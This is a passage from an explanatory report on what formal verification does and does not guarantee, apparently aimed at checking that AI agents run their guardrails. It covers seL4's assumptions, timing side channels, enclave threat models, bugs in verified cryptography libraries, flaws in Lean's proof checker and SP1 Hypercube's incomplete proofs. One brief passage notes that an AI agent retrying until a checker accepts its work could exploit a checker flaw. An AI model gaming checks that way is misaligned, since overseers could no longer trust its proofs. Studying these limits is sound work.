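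seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what must be true for the results to hold:

- Assembly code: about 340 lines of handwritten processor instructions (in the ARM version) are correct.
- Hardware: the processor behaves as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- Hardware management: the kernel correctly manages caches (small, fast memories that hold recently used data) and the hardware that translates memory addresses.
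- Boot code: about 1,200 lines of startup code leave the kernel in the right initial state.
- Virtual memory: the developers found all the conditions under which the kernel's own memory accesses behave normally. The proof checker cannot confirm that they did.
- Devices: any device that can access memory directly, without going through the processor, is absent or well behaved.
- Side channels: the model includes every route by which information could leak. This applies only to the confidentiality proof, and the developers say openly that it is false.

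The developers regard the list of assumptions as a strength, since a reviewer can examine a few items instead of many thousands of lines of code. That is fair, but some of the assumptions are hard to meet. Many useful devices access memory directly, and the developers say that the drivers for these devices need verification too. *seL4 as a CPU Driver* (2024), a talk by researchers who want to derive the assumptions from real hardware, argues that the current assumptions do not match that hardware. A modern chip contains many components that run their own untrustworthy firmware, and the kernel controls only some of these components.

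Developers learn what seL4 does from its English-language reference manual, but the proofs concern its abstract specification. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, reports that nobody has yet proved that the specification delivers everything the manual leads developers to expect. One difficult case is a request that makes a program wait until another program signals it. Sison expects these proofs to be feasible and says some are almost complete.

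### Fetzer's argument

The philosopher James Fetzer thought hardware posed a deeper problem than a list of assumptions suggests. In "Program Verification: The Very Idea" (1988), he argued that the phrase "program verification" conflates algorithms with programs running on computers. An algorithm is a logical structure, so a proof can establish what follows from it. A running program is part of a physical process, and what it does depends on how the machine behaves. We learn about machines by observing them, and no number of observations guarantees what a machine will do next. Fetzer concluded that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing a program's performance by proof was "not even a theoretical possibility".

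Smith worried that designers may misdescribe the world a program operates in, but Fetzer's argument applies even to a program that adds two numbers, because the computer could break.

Many computer scientists were annoyed by the article and answered that nobody had promised such a guarantee. Their standard reply is that a correctness proof shows only that the program will meet its specification if the machine behaves like the model. Engineers can test whether it does, for instance by running a processor's instructions and comparing the results with the model. seL4's developers likewise accept that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain and say that people have to validate these "by other means".

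Fetzer was right that proof cannot deliver certainty about a machine, but the reply seems good enough for engineering, where people routinely rely on well-tested parts. The reply's weak point is that a test can confirm that a processor gives the right answers and still miss something else it does.

### Spectre and Meltdown

In January 2018, researchers disclosed flaws of this kind, called Spectre and Meltdown, in widely used processors. To save time, a processor guesses which instructions it will need next and starts on them early. If it guesses wrong, it discards the results, so the program still computes the right answer. But the discarded work can leave traces in the caches, and a program can detect these traces by timing its own memory accesses. Meltdown exposed memory that the hardware was supposed to reserve for the kernel. Spectre could make harmless code in a program leak that program's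 secrets.

Neither flaw refuted seL4's proofs. The confidentiality theorem covers storage channels, in which one program learns something from the stored data that the model describes. It supports no claims about timing channels, which leak information through how long operations take, because the verification "has no concept of time", as Heiser, Klein and Murray wrote in *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019). "Proved confidentiality" therefore does not mean that secrets cannot leak. The integrity results were also unaffected, since they don't depend on keeping secrets.

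seL4's developers knew about this omission. Members of the group had published a study of timing channels on seL4 in 2014, and Buckley and colleagues say the developers originally thought it infeasible to prove such channels absent. Users could learn from the published assumption that the proof did not cover timing channels, but this did not protect them from attacks that used those channels.

### Time protection

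The group's response was to try to bring timing inside the proof. Ge, Yarom and colleagues, in *Time Protection* (2018), argued that operating systems should prevent timing leaks as routinely as they protect memory. Their design sorts programs into security domains and stops one domain from affecting the speed of another:

1. The kernel divides the large caches outside the processor core, so that each domain has its own part.
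2. It cannot divide the small caches and prediction hardware inside the core, so it resets them whenever it switches domains.
3. A reset takes longer when there is more to clear, which could itself reveal something. The kernel therefore waits until a fixed worst-case time has passed before it starts the next domain.

The design worked well where the hardware allowed it, but the Intel-type and Arm processors that Ge and colleagues tested held some internal state that software could not reset. *Time Protection*, the Trustworthy Systems group's project page, states that complete time protection is impossible on current hardware. The group wants a new contract between hardware and software, in which processor makers guarantee that the kernel can divide or reset everything that affects timing.

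The hardware change can have little effect on chip size or speed. Adding a suitable reset instruction to a simple open-source processor increased the chip's size by 0.4%. In *fence.t.s*, Wistoff, Heiser and Benini (2024) adapted the idea to a faster and more complex core, which slowed it by 1.0%.

Buckley and colleagues then worked out how to prove that the protection works. They tracked every memory address that the kernel might touch while a domain runs. They could not reason about the exact sequence of accesses, because processors reorder instructions and manufacturers don't disclose the details. They proved that if all the tracked addresses stay within the domain's own share, and the hardware meets a list of requirements, no information leaks through timing between domains. The proof covers only a single processor core and domains that don't communicate at all.

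Applying this to the real kernel has been slow. Sison reported in *Where are we with Time Protection?* (September 2026) that the verification was still unfinished. Under the original plan, tracking the addresses broke many existing proofs, and more than 685 breakages remained after the team had fixed others. The work also stopped when a grant ran out, and restarted in 2025 with German government funding. A partner company, PlanV, plans to verify the reset instruction, which would replace one of the hardware assumptions with a proof.

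### Two enclave designs with security proofs

A proof that covers the hardware design as well as the software should leave less to assume. In *Mind the Gap*, Bognar, Van Bulck and Piessens (2022) examined two such research designs, Sancus and VRASED, which protect code on small embedded processors. The version of Sancus they studied had a proof that enclaves stay isolated even when the processor interrupts them. VRASED is a verified attestation system, so it is close to the mechanisms that agent developers use.

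Bognar and colleagues looked for assumptions in the proofs that did not hold for the working systems, and found ways to break the security of both designs. In some cases, the processor did things that the formal model ruled out or left out. In others, the model assumed a weaker attacker than the device would face in practice.

Like the errors in CompCert's machine models, these mismatches are hard to find by rereading the proof, since the proof itself can be flawless. Finding them requires comparing the model with the device, which Bognar and colleagues could do because both designs were open-source. Outsiders rarely have that much access to a commercial processor.

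The researchers still see value in proofs. They point out that constructing a proof can uncover weaknesses, and that an attacker's failure to break a system is only partial evidence of its security. Two of them later worked with formal methods specialists on Busi, Degano and colleagues' *Exceptions Prove the Rule*, which investigates and repairs the side channels that remained in the provably secure interrupt handling. Attack research can thus supply the tests that the standard reply to Fetzer calls for.

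### What Intel and AMD leave out of scope

Commercial enclaves have a published threat model, a statement of which attackers the product is supposed to resist. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines, mainly so that customers can run private work on a computer someone else controls. *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) explains that TDX aims to isolate a virtual machine from the host platform.

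In 2025, researchers with physical access to the machines obtained attestation signing keys from current Intel server processors, so a valid signature does not prove that genuine protection was in place.

Leaking a signing key damages attestation more than leaking ordinary data, because whoever holds the key can vouch for software that never ran. Even so, Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), an announcement named after the research, repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation.

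Intel has since set out TDX's limits in more detail. In a technical paper revised in April, Intel (2026) describes TDX as protecting a virtual machine from the "cloud administrator", among others. In the paper's table of protections, Intel promises confidentiality, integrity and resistance to replay (someone restoring old data) against software attacks. Against physical attacks, it promises partial confidentiality, at most partial integrity and no resistance to replay. A customer who read only the first description could easily miss that TDX covers an administrator who attacks through software but mostly doesn't cover one who can open the server.

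The exclusions go beyond physical access. In *Confidential Computing*, Bertani and colleagues compare four commercial designs and list architectural side channels as out of scope for all of them. A research tool showed that whoever controls an AMD host could still observe known side channels. AMD responded in its *SNPeek* bulletin that these techniques were also out of scope, but pointed to new processor features that address some of them. seL4's confidentiality proof has a similar exclusion, but the seL4 project is trying to remove it by proof.

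A vendor may still fix something outside its threat model. In December 2025, AMD released mitigations for another attack that needs physical access, and AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes them as an extra layer of defence. Protections within the threat model can also have flaws. In February 2026, AMD listed a flaw that could let a malicious host cause a partial loss of confidentiality, the kind of attack SEV-SNP is meant to prevent. The threat model mainly shows customers which failures the vendor accepts responsibility for.

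### Who holds the machine

Some customers had assumed more than the vendors promised, including several blockchain networks that relied on attestation when deciding whether to trust a stranger's server. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 analysis by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, found that every network that responded publicly to the 2025 research either already had other controls on who could join or added them afterwards.

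The engineer separates three claims that people often merge: the hardware isolates the program, the attestation identifies the program, and someone trustworthy has custody of the machine and protects it from tampering. Intel and AMD provide the isolation and attestation, but they do not say where a processor ended up after they sold it.

Custody of the server matters especially when the agent's developer is the party under suspicion. In the usual cloud arrangement, the customer whose program runs in the enclave wants the protection to work, whereas a developer who falsely advertises a guardrail wants it to fail. If that developer also owns the server, they have the physical access that vendors exclude from their threat models. An attestation from that server could pass every signature and measurement check without showing that the guardrail ran.

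A machine in a large cloud provider's data centre is different, because the developer only rents it and cannot touch it. The trust that Jin and colleagues place in AWS therefore does useful work against a dishonest developer. But the user also needs evidence that the machine really is in the provider's hands, and the Ritual analysis found that this varies:

| Where the enclave runs | Signed evidence of who holds the machine | What the user still cannot check |
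|---|---|---|
| AWS Nitro | Yes, AWS signs the attestation | Whether someone inside AWS has interfered |
| Microsoft Azure | Yes, through a Microsoft certificate | Whether Microsoft's own software layer matches its published source |
| Google Cloud, ordinary confidential virtual machines | No | Whether the machine is Google's, and what its unpublished firmware source contains |
| Servers rented from smaller hosts, such as OVH | No | Whether the machine is in a data centre at all |

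Google also offers a more restricted service, Confidential Space, which does come with a Google signature. AWS Nitro does not encrypt memory the way Intel's and AMD's products do, so it protects less against an AWS employee with physical access. The benefit of a cloud-held machine disappears when the cloud provider also develops the agent, because the company under scrutiny then holds the machine.

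Physical security at these companies is substantial. The analysis describes guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control at Google's data centres. It concludes that relying on these measures is reasonable for most purposes, but treats quieter routes, such as a secret government order to the provider, as a greater concern. Such an order threatens confidentiality in particular, because each additional company that holds a secret is another place where it can leak. Using more companies can instead protect integrity, because if several run the same task and compare the results, one honest company can expose a false result.

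### Vouching for a machine's location

The main change under way in 2026 is an attempt to make attestations also show who controls the processor. Intel has published a specification called Platform Ownership Endorsement, under which a hosting company signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. The user would check this signature along with Intel's. A smaller host could then offer the same kind of evidence as AWS, and an attestation from a developer's own server would lack an endorsement from any host the user trusts. When the Ritual engineer wrote the analysis, Intel had not released the software needed to use the specification, and AMD had announced no equivalent. Google was reportedly working on its own way of linking attestations to its machines.

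A separate project, Proof of Cloud, is for cases where the host will not sign. People currently visit each processor to confirm that a particular provider controls it. This does not scale well, and the project's planned automatic checks are not yet running.

One reader objected that the analysis explains why nobody should trust enclaves, then recommends trusting a few cloud companies. The engineer replied that the 2025 attacks require possession of the machine, and a reputable data centre denies outsiders that possession. This answers the objection for the case of a dishonest developer, but the user still has to trust whoever signs the endorsement. Hardware that resists tampering by its own owner would remove that need, but the engineer expects it to take years.

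## Bugs in the verified libraries HACL*, libcrux and lean-zip

Firefox and Linux use code from HACL*, a library of formally verified cryptography. It provides the operations behind secure connections, such as agreeing on a key, encrypting data and computing hashes. Researchers at the French institute Inria, Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University wrote it in F*, a programming language with its own proof checker, and a translator turns most of the F* into C. The proofs rule out memory errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer, and show that what each algorithm computes matches its mathematical specification.

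*The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) describes the bug record of HACL* since 2017. Bhargavan helped develop HACL* and is now chief research scientist at Cryspen, a company that builds on it. The project generates 135,000 lines of C and assembly code from 245,000 lines of verified F*. It also needs 1,800 lines of unverified C routines, called stubs, to handle matters such as differences between machines.

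In nine years, the developers found two errors in the specifications. Bugs in the stubs were more common, and users tended to find them by running the library on machines that the project's automatic tests did not cover. For example, processors store the bytes of a number in different orders, and a stub that assumes the wrong order will scramble the number. Bhargavan doesn't say how many stub bugs there were, but the stubs are little more than 1% the size of the generated code, so bugs were heavily concentrated there.

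Correcting the two specifications also required changing the code and the proofs. The developers had proved that the code matched the specifications, so the code presumably contained the same mistakes.

### Thirteen bugs in libcrux and hpke-rs

Cryspen's own library, libcrux, is written in Rust. It combines HACL* code with newer algorithms, including two standards designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers: ML-KEM, for agreeing on secret keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures. To verify the newer algorithms, Cryspen uses the tool hax, which translates Rust into F* for the F* checker to examine. A related library, hpke-rs, encrypts messages to a recipient's public key.

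*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in the two libraries, eleven of them new. Nine were in unverified code and four in formal specifications or proofs. Current versions of the paper call Cryspen "CE Labs". Kobeissi works at Symbolic Software, a company that audits cryptographic code and has since released a competitor to hpke-rs. The company therefore has a commercial interest in the findings, but anyone can check them against the particular lines of public code they cite.

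A bug in the handling of AES-GCM, an encryption method that also detects tampering, shows how unverified code can mishandle a correct result from verified code. The verified decryption routine returned an error when a message was corrupt. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) explains that the unverified wrapper around it discarded the error and crashed the program, so one corrupt message could take down a service. The file already contained the correct error handling, but a programmer had disabled it.

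The bug with the most visible consequences was another byte-order mix-up, this time between versions of the code for different processors. It left some Signal users unable to decrypt messages until it was fixed.

The clearest of the four specification and proof errors takes some arithmetic to explain. ML-KEM saves space by rounding numbers to a few bits and later scaling them back up. To scale up a number x that has d bits, the standard multiplies it by 3329, divides by 2^d and rounds to the nearest whole number. Programs usually drop the remainder when they divide whole numbers, so programmers get the nearest one by adding half the divisor first:

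(3329 × x + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d

Cryspen's specification added 1664 instead of 2^(d−1). The number 1664 belongs in the neighbouring compression formula, which divides by 3329, and the specification's author apparently copied it from there. For one-bit numbers, the specification turned 0 into 832 instead of 0, and 1 into 2496 instead of 1665.

The specification's formula and the standard's formula never agree at four of ML-KEM's five settings. At the 11-bit setting, they agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 possible numbers, including zero. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) therefore exaggerates slightly when it states that the specification and the standard disagree on every input.

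The Rust code that people run used the correct formula. The specification also mistakenly left out a conversion step during encryption, but the Rust code included that step.

### Proofs that nobody ran

A proof that code matches its specification should fail if the code is right and the specification is wrong. In HACL*, the proofs succeeded because the code and the specification had the same mistakes. In libcrux, attempting a proof would have exposed the wrong constant, but the build settings made F* accept the relevant module without checking its proofs. The project's status page still listed that module as fully verified.

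The third error was a false claim in a proof, that each number the code reads from a certain 12-bit format fits in a single bit. Such numbers can be as large as 4,095. The F* checker never examined this step because the module was on a list of slow ones that the build skipped by default. Symbolic Software found no automatic job in the project that turned on full checking. The documentation listed this module as verified too, although a comment at the top of the file gave its status as "Lax".

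Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in CE Labs’ libcrux* (2026) describes the fourth error, which was in the formal model of some Intel processor instructions used by ML-DSA. One definition multiplied x by itself instead of by y. Cryspen had also given F* several axioms about this operation. The axioms described ordinary multiplication, so they contradicted the definition.

Symbolic Software concludes that any proof built on these axioms is unsound. The practical effect may be smaller, because Cryspen had hidden the definition from the solver, the program that does most of F*'s reasoning, so the solver worked only from the axioms. Conclusions that follow from correct facts about multiplication hold for real multiplication, even if the definition is wrong. However, a later proof could also use the definition, which contradicts the axioms, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. The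 error did not affect the running program, which uses the processor's real multiplication.

### Kobeissi's five types

Kobeissi sorts the bugs into five types of boundary failure, and Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt* summarises them. The table gives an example bug for each type.

| Type of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Platform-specific instructions do not behave as the proofs assume | On some Arm machines, a substitute for a missing instruction corrupted hashes, so the same seed produced different keys |
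| Code that calls a verified routine omits a check or mishandles an error | The AES-GCM wrapper crashed instead of reporting a corrupt message |
| The specification is consistent but omits something that users need | The code accepted two forms of the same signature, whereas Bitcoin's rules allow only one |
| Code that assembles verified parts gets a detail wrong | Key generation adjusted the random seed before hashing it, when the standard adjusts the hash afterwards |
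| The specification or proof is itself wrong | The decompression formula added 1664 |

The bugs vary a lot in severity. The key-generation mistake reduced the number of possible keys from 2^256 to 2^251, which is still far too many to search. Another bug in hpke-rs could have exposed message contents, but only after more than four billion messages in a single session.

More checking would have caught the wrong constant but not the signature problem. In Jackson's terms, a program can satisfy its specification S even when S is too weak to guarantee the requirement R. Someone has to know how Bitcoin uses signatures to notice that anything is missing from the specification.

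### Bhargavan's reply

The first version of Kobeissi's paper appeared on February 5, 2026. Bhargavan's article followed on February 12, and Symbolic Software treated it as Cryspen's response. The four specification and proof errors were not yet public when Bhargavan wrote the article. Kobeissi kept revising the paper until June 25, so the article doesn't address much of what the paper now contains.

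Bhargavan argues that verification removes whole classes of bugs from large parts of a program and lets reviewers concentrate on the rest. He says that experience leads us to expect bugs in stubs and wrappers, and that verified libraries need ordinary testing as much as any others. He acknowledges two recent libcrux bugs, both in unverified code. One was his own mistake in the substitute instruction that corrupted hashes, and it went unnoticed because the newer Arm machines used for testing never ran that code. He also stresses that libcrux is still pre-release and that its documentation records what Cryspen has proved.

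The article then says that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" and invites people to look for some. Symbolic Software responded by reporting the three ML-KEM errors.

Whether those errors refute Bhargavan's statement depends on what "verified code" means. If it means only the running program, they don't, because none of the four is known to have made the program give a wrong answer. *cross checking post quantum kem part 2* also provides independent evidence that the program is sound, reporting about 10 million comparisons between libcrux's ML-KEM and other libraries with no disagreements.

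Where F* accepted a module without checking it, the code was right because programmers had written and tested it carefully. A user who read "verified" on the status page would have believed that F* had proved the code correct.

The two sides also give conflicting accounts of how the project checks its proofs. Bhargavan says all the code must pass verification before any change enters the library. Symbolic Software found that the standard settings exempted whole modules. Both could be accurate if the automatic checks ran on every change but skipped the exempt modules, in which case a passing result would not show that all the code had been verified.

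Symbolic Software says that Cryspen blocked its account and rejected its proposed fixes, then adopted them. Bhargavan asks reviewers to be constructive and patient. Cryspen fixed two bugs in its ML-DSA signature checker on March 4 and credited the person who found them. It had also begun rewriting its documentation to describe its guarantees more precisely. It does not appear to have replied publicly to the four findings about specifications and proofs.

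### Amazon's library and the audit

Kobeissi compared Cryspen's practice with that of Amazon Web Services, which maintains a partly verified cryptographic library. Both projects had the same five types of failure, but Amazon managed them better. According to Red Sky Alliance, Amazon states that its proofs cover only parts of its libraries, checks the proofs automatically after each change, and keeps machine-readable records of what it has verified on which platforms.

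This is good evidence that Cryspen's problems were avoidable, although a comparison of two projects cannot show how common they are elsewhere. Kobeissi also proposes an audit that needs only a text editor and standard command-line tools:

1. Find the verification boundary by looking for annotations and build settings that exempt code from checking.
2. Compare the formal specification with the published standard, especially its constants, conversion steps and limits on values.
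3. Confirm that the checker really examines the proofs.
4. Compare the public claims with the build settings.

An auditor would have found the 1664 in the second step and the skipped modules in the third. Neither step requires writing a proof.

Even after all four steps, the proof relies on trusting hax to translate the Rust code correctly. F* checks the translation rather than the Rust code itself, so a proof can succeed even if the two behave differently. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* reports several ways this can happen, but states that hax "verifies what it claims to verify" for simple functions with precise specifications.

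### lean-zip and its round-trip theorem

Lean is a programming language and proof checker. Ten AI agents used it to write lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, and to prove it correct. One of its main theorems is that compressing data smaller than a gigabyte, at any compression level, and then decompressing it returns the original data.

A "compressor" that returned every file unchanged would satisfy this guarantee, so users also depend on lean-zip's other proofs, which cover the compression format and checksums. The guarantee applies only to data that lean-zip's own compressor produced, but a program that opens files from the internet will also receive damaged and malicious ones.

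kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt in April 2026 to break the library. The tester gave the code to Claude after removing the theorems and documentation, so that Claude would not give up early on software it knew to be verified. Claude set up 16 fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of altered inputs and watch for crashes. It also wrote 48 files by hand, modelled on past attacks on zlib.

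In about 19 hours, the fuzzers ran the code 105,823,818 times and found no memory errors in the application code. They did find two flaws elsewhere:

- **The archive reader.** This part of lean-zip opens ZIP files. It believed the size that a file claimed for its contents without comparing it with the file's real size. A tiny file could therefore make the program request more memory than the computer had and crash. The ordinary unzip program checks the size first.
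- **The Lean runtime.** Every compiled Lean program relies on this supporting code, which is written in C++. When a program asked for an extremely large amount of memory, the runtime could reserve far too little and then write past the end of it. The flaw affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point.

The proofs did not cover the flaw in the reader because nobody had stated a theorem about that part of the program. A crash on a malicious file is consistent with the round-trip theorem, just as the extra signature in libcrux was consistent with its specification. A theorem that the reader handles every possible file safely would have covered the flaw, but the agents would have had to think of it first.

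The runtime flaw is harder to guard against. A Lean proof is about mathematical functions, which don't run out of memory or write to the wrong place. The runtime runs those functions on a real machine, so it is part of the trusted computing base of every Lean program. More theorems about lean-zip would not have exposed the flaw. Lean (2026) fixed it on April 14 in version 4.28.1, and the runtime now reports an out-of-memory error instead.

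The reader passed on the false size, so a malicious file could reach the runtime flaw. A single check in the reader would have protected lean-zip's users from both flaws, though other Lean programs would still have needed the runtime fix.

kirancodes.me compares the result with the Csmith study, which found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimiser. The comparison is fair as to where the bugs were, but the test says less about lean-zip's theorems than it seems to. The fuzzers mainly looked for crashes and memory errors, and Lean as a language prevents most memory errors whether or not the programmer proves anything. Even the archive reader, which had no theorems, made none of its own. To test the value of the round-trip theorem, someone would have to compare lean-zip with an unverified Lean compressor and count wrong outputs.

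### Proofs about machine code

Several projects have since moved verification closer to the processor. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. A proof about compiled code applies to the instructions the processor runs, so users no longer have to trust the compiler or a translator such as hax.

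In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of Signal's own library at this level. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. Those 26,000 lines contain the specifications and a model of how the processor's instructions behave.

That is a ratio of 250 to 1, which greatly reduces how much people need to review. But 26,000 lines is still a lot to read closely, and one wrong number stayed in a libcrux specification for about eighteen months.

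Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental cryptography library written entirely by AI, takes a similar approach in assembly code for six types of processor. Its proofs also show that the code takes the same time whatever the secret data is. Bhargavan acknowledges that libcrux has no such proof for the compiled program, because a compiler can turn carefully written code into code whose timing reveals secrets.

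### Flaws in Lean's proof checker

AlphaProof Code and Verified Garbage both rely on Lean, as do proofs about the zkVM SP1 Hypercube. These proofs depend most on Lean's kernel, the small program that checks them. Unlike a runtime flaw, which can make a program misbehave, a kernel flaw can let someone "prove" a false theorem. Lean's developers fixed two kernel flaws in July 2026.

Patrick Hulin found the first flaw with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean (2026) fixed it on July 22 in version 4.32.1. To exploit it, an attacker had to run a malicious proof-building program in the same process as the kernel. Such a program already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted, so the flaw gave attackers little new. It also did not affect comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from people who may be dishonest.

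The second flaw, which Ramana Kumar discovered, was more serious because it worked even against comparator. Lean's developers fixed it on July 28 in version 4.32.2 (Lean, 2026). Nanoda, a separate proof checker, had an unrelated flaw, and Kumar showed that a single malicious proof could exploit both. Two checkers therefore give less protection against an attacker who can study both than against accidents. The developers advised anyone who handles untrusted proofs to update nanoda as well, and promised to invest in more independent checkers.

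Neither flaw gives much reason to doubt honestly written proofs. Both required a program built to make the kernel accept an invalid proof, which an honest author would be very unlikely to write by accident. Anyone can recheck an old proof with the repaired kernel, which would reject it if it depended on either flaw.

AI-written proofs may need this precaution more often. An agent that keeps trying until the checker accepts its work could come across a flaw without anyone intending to cheat.

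In September 2026, Trail of Bits reported a different problem, which it had found while using GPT-5.6 to review code. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* shows Lean accepting a bogus proof of that theorem. Lean lets a proof settle a step by running compiled code and trusting the answer, which adds the compiler to the trusted computing base. The bogus proof relied on one unusual case where the compiled code gave a different answer from Lean's own mathematical definition, not on a flaw in the kernel.

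A dishonest author could have used this to deceive readers who checked only that Lean had accepted a proof. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and this shortcut appears in that list as an extra axiom. Proofs that don't use the shortcut were unaffected, and an honest author who did use it would be very unlikely to hit the faulty case by chance. The Lean team merged a fix for the related memory problem about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch within five days.

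## SP1 Hypercube, a verified system for proving execution

SP1 Hypercube, a zkVM made by Succinct, produces proofs of execution and has itself been through formal verification in Lean. The draft standard ERC-8354 names SP1 as one possible way to produce its proofs, so a fault in SP1 could affect how an agent proves that it followed a policy.

### From instructions to equations

To use a zkVM, a developer writes a program in an ordinary language, usually Rust, and compiles it. Most zkVMs run the instructions of RISC-V, an open processor standard. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing*, describe how the zkVM then proves a run:

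1. The executor, the part of the zkVM that runs the program, carries out one instruction at a time. It records every intermediate value in a table, with a row for each step.
2. A fixed set of equations defines what a correct row looks like.
3. The prover, whoever is operating the zkVM, produces a short cryptographic proof that the numbers in the table satisfy every equation.
4. The verifier checks the proof in milliseconds, without seeing the table or running the program again.

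The equations use a kind of arithmetic in which numbers wrap round to zero at a large prime, which is 2,130,706,433 in SP1 Hypercube. Processors wrap at powers of two instead. The zkVM therefore has to split numbers into small pieces and rebuild ordinary computer arithmetic out of them. zkSecurity's *Clean*, a post from a company that audits this kind of software, has a simple example, the addition of two numbers from 0 to 255:

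x + y = z + 256 × carry

Here z is the result and the carry records whether the sum went past 255. For 200 + 100, an 8-bit processor gives z = 44 with a carry of 1. These values satisfy the equation, but so do z = 300 and a carry of 0. The zkVM therefore needs two more rules, that the carry is 0 or 1 and that z is below 256. If its designers forget the second rule, a dishonest prover can claim the wrong answer and still satisfy every equation.

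SP1 divides this work among "chips", each with its own table and equations for a few related instructions. The addition chip's table has 34 columns and the division chip's has 247. A bus connects the tables. When one chip relies on a value from another, the bus checks that the other chip supplied it.

### Soundness and completeness

A proof system is sound if a dishonest prover has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. It is complete if an honest prover can prove every true statement. Missing equations usually damage soundness, while overly strict equations or a prover that crashes damage completeness.

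Suppose a refund tool pays only when it receives a zero-knowledge proof that the guardrail approved the refund. A soundness flaw might let a dishonest developer produce a proof that the tool accepts for a refund the guardrail refused. If the system had a completeness flaw, it might be impossible to prove that the guardrail approved a refund, so the customer would not get the money.

Soundness flaws are usually worse, but completeness flaws can also do a lot of damage. zkSecurity's *Introducing zkvmBlast* discusses plans for Ethereum to require a proof for each block of transactions. If an attacker could write a valid transaction that no prover can handle, the whole network might stall.

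### The October 2025 announcement

On October 9, 2025, Succinct announced that it and Nethermind Security's formal verification team had verified "the entire core" of SP1 Hypercube. Succinct's *Formal Verification of SP1 Hypercube* lists 62 instructions: 41 for arithmetic and logic, 10 for control flow (mostly jumps and branches) and 11 for reading and writing memory.

The two teams extracted the equations from SP1's Rust code into Lean and compared them with the official formal model of RISC-V, which is written in Sail, a language for describing processors. The theorem for each instruction was meant to state that if a row satisfies all the equations and its starting values match the state of a RISC-V machine, then SP1 and that machine are in the same state after the instruction.

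This is soundness for a single step. It does not establish that every correct step has a row that satisfies the equations. Proving that would require reasoning about how the prover fills in the table, which is a separate part of the software.

Succinct declared several assumptions and limits:

- Lean's kernel is correct. (Its developers have since fixed two flaws in it.)
- The extraction tool copied the equations faithfully.
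- The Lean version of the RISC-V model matches the official standard.
- The bus and the underlying proof system are correct, both in theory and as written.
- Certain fixed lookup tables have the right contents.
- The teams had not yet proved anything about memory consistency, which means that a program reads back what it last wrote.

These are large exceptions. The bus and the proof system are what turn thousands of correct rows into a proof about a whole program.

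### Fifty-one of 62

In *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, a review that the Ethereum Foundation published in May, Gunton (2026) went through the Lean code to see what the two teams had proved and counted 51 complete and correct proofs.

| Instructions | Announced | Complete and correct | Problems with the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and logic | 41 | 40 | SLTI's theorem had contradictory assumptions |
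| Control flow | 10 | 7 | JALR's theorem excluded valid inputs, and LUI and AUIPC had no theorem |
| Memory | 11 | 4 | Six load instructions had unfinished proofs, four of them also with the wrong specification, and LD had no theorem |

Nethermind's contract covered only the arithmetic group, and Succinct wrote the proofs for the other two itself. Ten of the eleven gaps were therefore in proofs that Succinct wrote about its own product. That might reflect less experience with verification, but the memory instructions also needed more assumptions and may have been harder to verify.

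Some of the gaps were easy to see. Lean lets a programmer write "sorry" in place of a missing proof step, and it can list the theorems that depend on a "sorry". Succinct's announcement did not mention the unfinished proofs or the missing theorems.

### A jump that SP1 could not prove

The JALR instruction adds a fixed offset to a number in a register and makes the program jump to the resulting address. The RISC-V standard requires the processor to set the last binary digit of the sum to zero before jumping. If the sum is 1,001, the program should jump to 1,000.

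SP1 left out this step. It kept 1,001 as the address, but one of its equations required the address to be a multiple of 4. The prover crashed on such inputs, and the verifier would have rejected the result if the prover had continued.

The theorem about JALR did not reveal the problem because it assumed that the sum was already a multiple of 4, which excluded exactly the inputs on which SP1 failed. According to a comment in the code, this assumption could be proved from the equations in a newer version of SP1. Proving it would have made the theorem look stronger without exposing the fault, because the equations reject a sum of 1,001 and the theorem would cover only rows that satisfy them.

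The standard RISC-V Architectural Certification Tests, which compare a processor's behaviour with a reference model, exposed the fault. SP1's executor, in version 6.0.2, passed 62 of the 64 tests and failed those for JALR and FENCE. SP1 had never implemented FENCE, and Succinct had not claimed to have verified it.

The JALR fault affected completeness and did not let anyone prove anything false. Gunton thinks its practical effect may have been small, since compilers almost never produce such addresses, but warns that an attacker could have used it to deny service. Succinct acknowledged the report promptly and fixed the fault in version 6.1.0. Wen and colleagues later found the same mistake in Pico, another zkVM, and its developers have also fixed it.

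Testing the executor alone can miss faults too. RISC-V has a register that always holds zero, so if a program adds 7 and 3 and writes the sum there, the processor discards it. zkSecurity found that SP1 6.0.2 ran such a program correctly but could not prove the run. Succinct has fixed this as well.

### A theorem with impossible assumptions

SLTI writes 1 if the number in a register is smaller than a constant, and 0 otherwise. The chip that handles it also handles similar instructions, and its table has columns that show which instruction a row is for. Because of a copying mistake, the theorem for SLTI assumed that one of these columns was 0 and also that it was 1.

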